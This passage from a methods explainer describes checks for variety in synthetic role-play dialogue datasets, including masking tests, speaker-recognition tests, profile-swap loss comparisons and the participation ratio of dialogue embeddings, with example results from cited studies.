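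Training on human text didn't guarantee variety either. The team fine-tuned two small models on the teachers' comments. Questions appeared in 27% of the training comments but in 41.5% of the models' own, and the models often used stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" They also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did. A student model trained on novels might exaggerate the most common habits of fictional speech in the same way.

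### Checks before training

A builder can adapt the masking test to find characters who differ only in biographical facts. Suppose Rennie says, "I kept the light at Skerry Head for thirty-one years, and it did me no harm," and Tait says, "I sewed curtains in Moor Street for twenty-six years, and it did me no harm." With the work, place and number masked, the two lines are identical. If masking sharply raises the overlap between characters, most of their apparent variety comes from their biographies.

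A speaker test like Yu and colleagues' detects voices that have merged when it is run on the masked text with similar characters as the wrong choices. Human readers should also take the test on a sample, in case the judge has trouble recognising speakers in general.

The builder can find replies that don't depend on the profile by swapping profiles. The builder measures the student's loss on Rennie's replies with his own profile in the prompt, then with the ferry cook's. If the loss is 2.0 both times, the replies suit either man. A loss of 2.6 with the wrong profile would be a better sign that the replies depend on Rennie's profile. The loss should also differ when names and places in the replies are masked, since those alone could produce a gap.

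A program can list everything each character says about their family, work and past across the whole dataset, and a judge can then check the list for contradictions between dialogues. Shared templates are easier to see when every character faces the same situation, such as an upset visitor. The dataset builder labels what each character does, in order, and counts how often the most common sequence appears. Human replies to the same situation would show how much repetition is normal.

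A dataset may also vary a lot in only a few ways. To detect this, Stolte and Fetzer (2026), in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, turn each dialogue into an embedding and find the independent directions along which the embeddings vary. If λᵢ is the variance in direction i, the participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

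The participation ratio gives the number of equally important directions that would produce the same spread. Variances of 4, 4 and 4 give 144/48 = 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4. The average squared distance between dialogues cannot distinguish these cases because the total variance is 12 in both.

One comparison used two sets of generated conversations between clinicians and patients. For one set, a program drew a different style, personality and order of topics for each conversation. With 51 dialogues from each set, the ratio was 23.3 for the varied set and 9.2 for the plainer one. The average distance was lower for the varied set (0.076) than for the plainer one (0.089), the opposite of what the added variety should produce. The ratio depends on the number and length of the dialogues, so it is comparable only between sets that match in both. It also doesn't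 show whether the variety lies in the characters or in their subjects. Having every character answer a questionnaire and applying the persona-collapse measures would test the characters more directly.

Running these checks before and after filtering shows whether the judge is removing unusual replies. If the ratio falls, or the most common way of comforting a visitor becomes more common, the builder can remove replies with faults such as contradictions instead of keeping only the highest-scoring ones.

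A small training run can test whether the extra variety helps a student model. Stolte and Fetzer fine-tuned the same model separately on 51 dialogues from each of their sets to fill in medical forms from conversations. It filled in 64.8% of the fields correctly after training on the varied set and 57.5% after training on the plain set. They trained only once on each set, and the test scripts came from the same process as the varied set, which may have favoured the model trained on that set. For role-play, the builder would have the small student model play new characters and repeat the speaker test on those characters.
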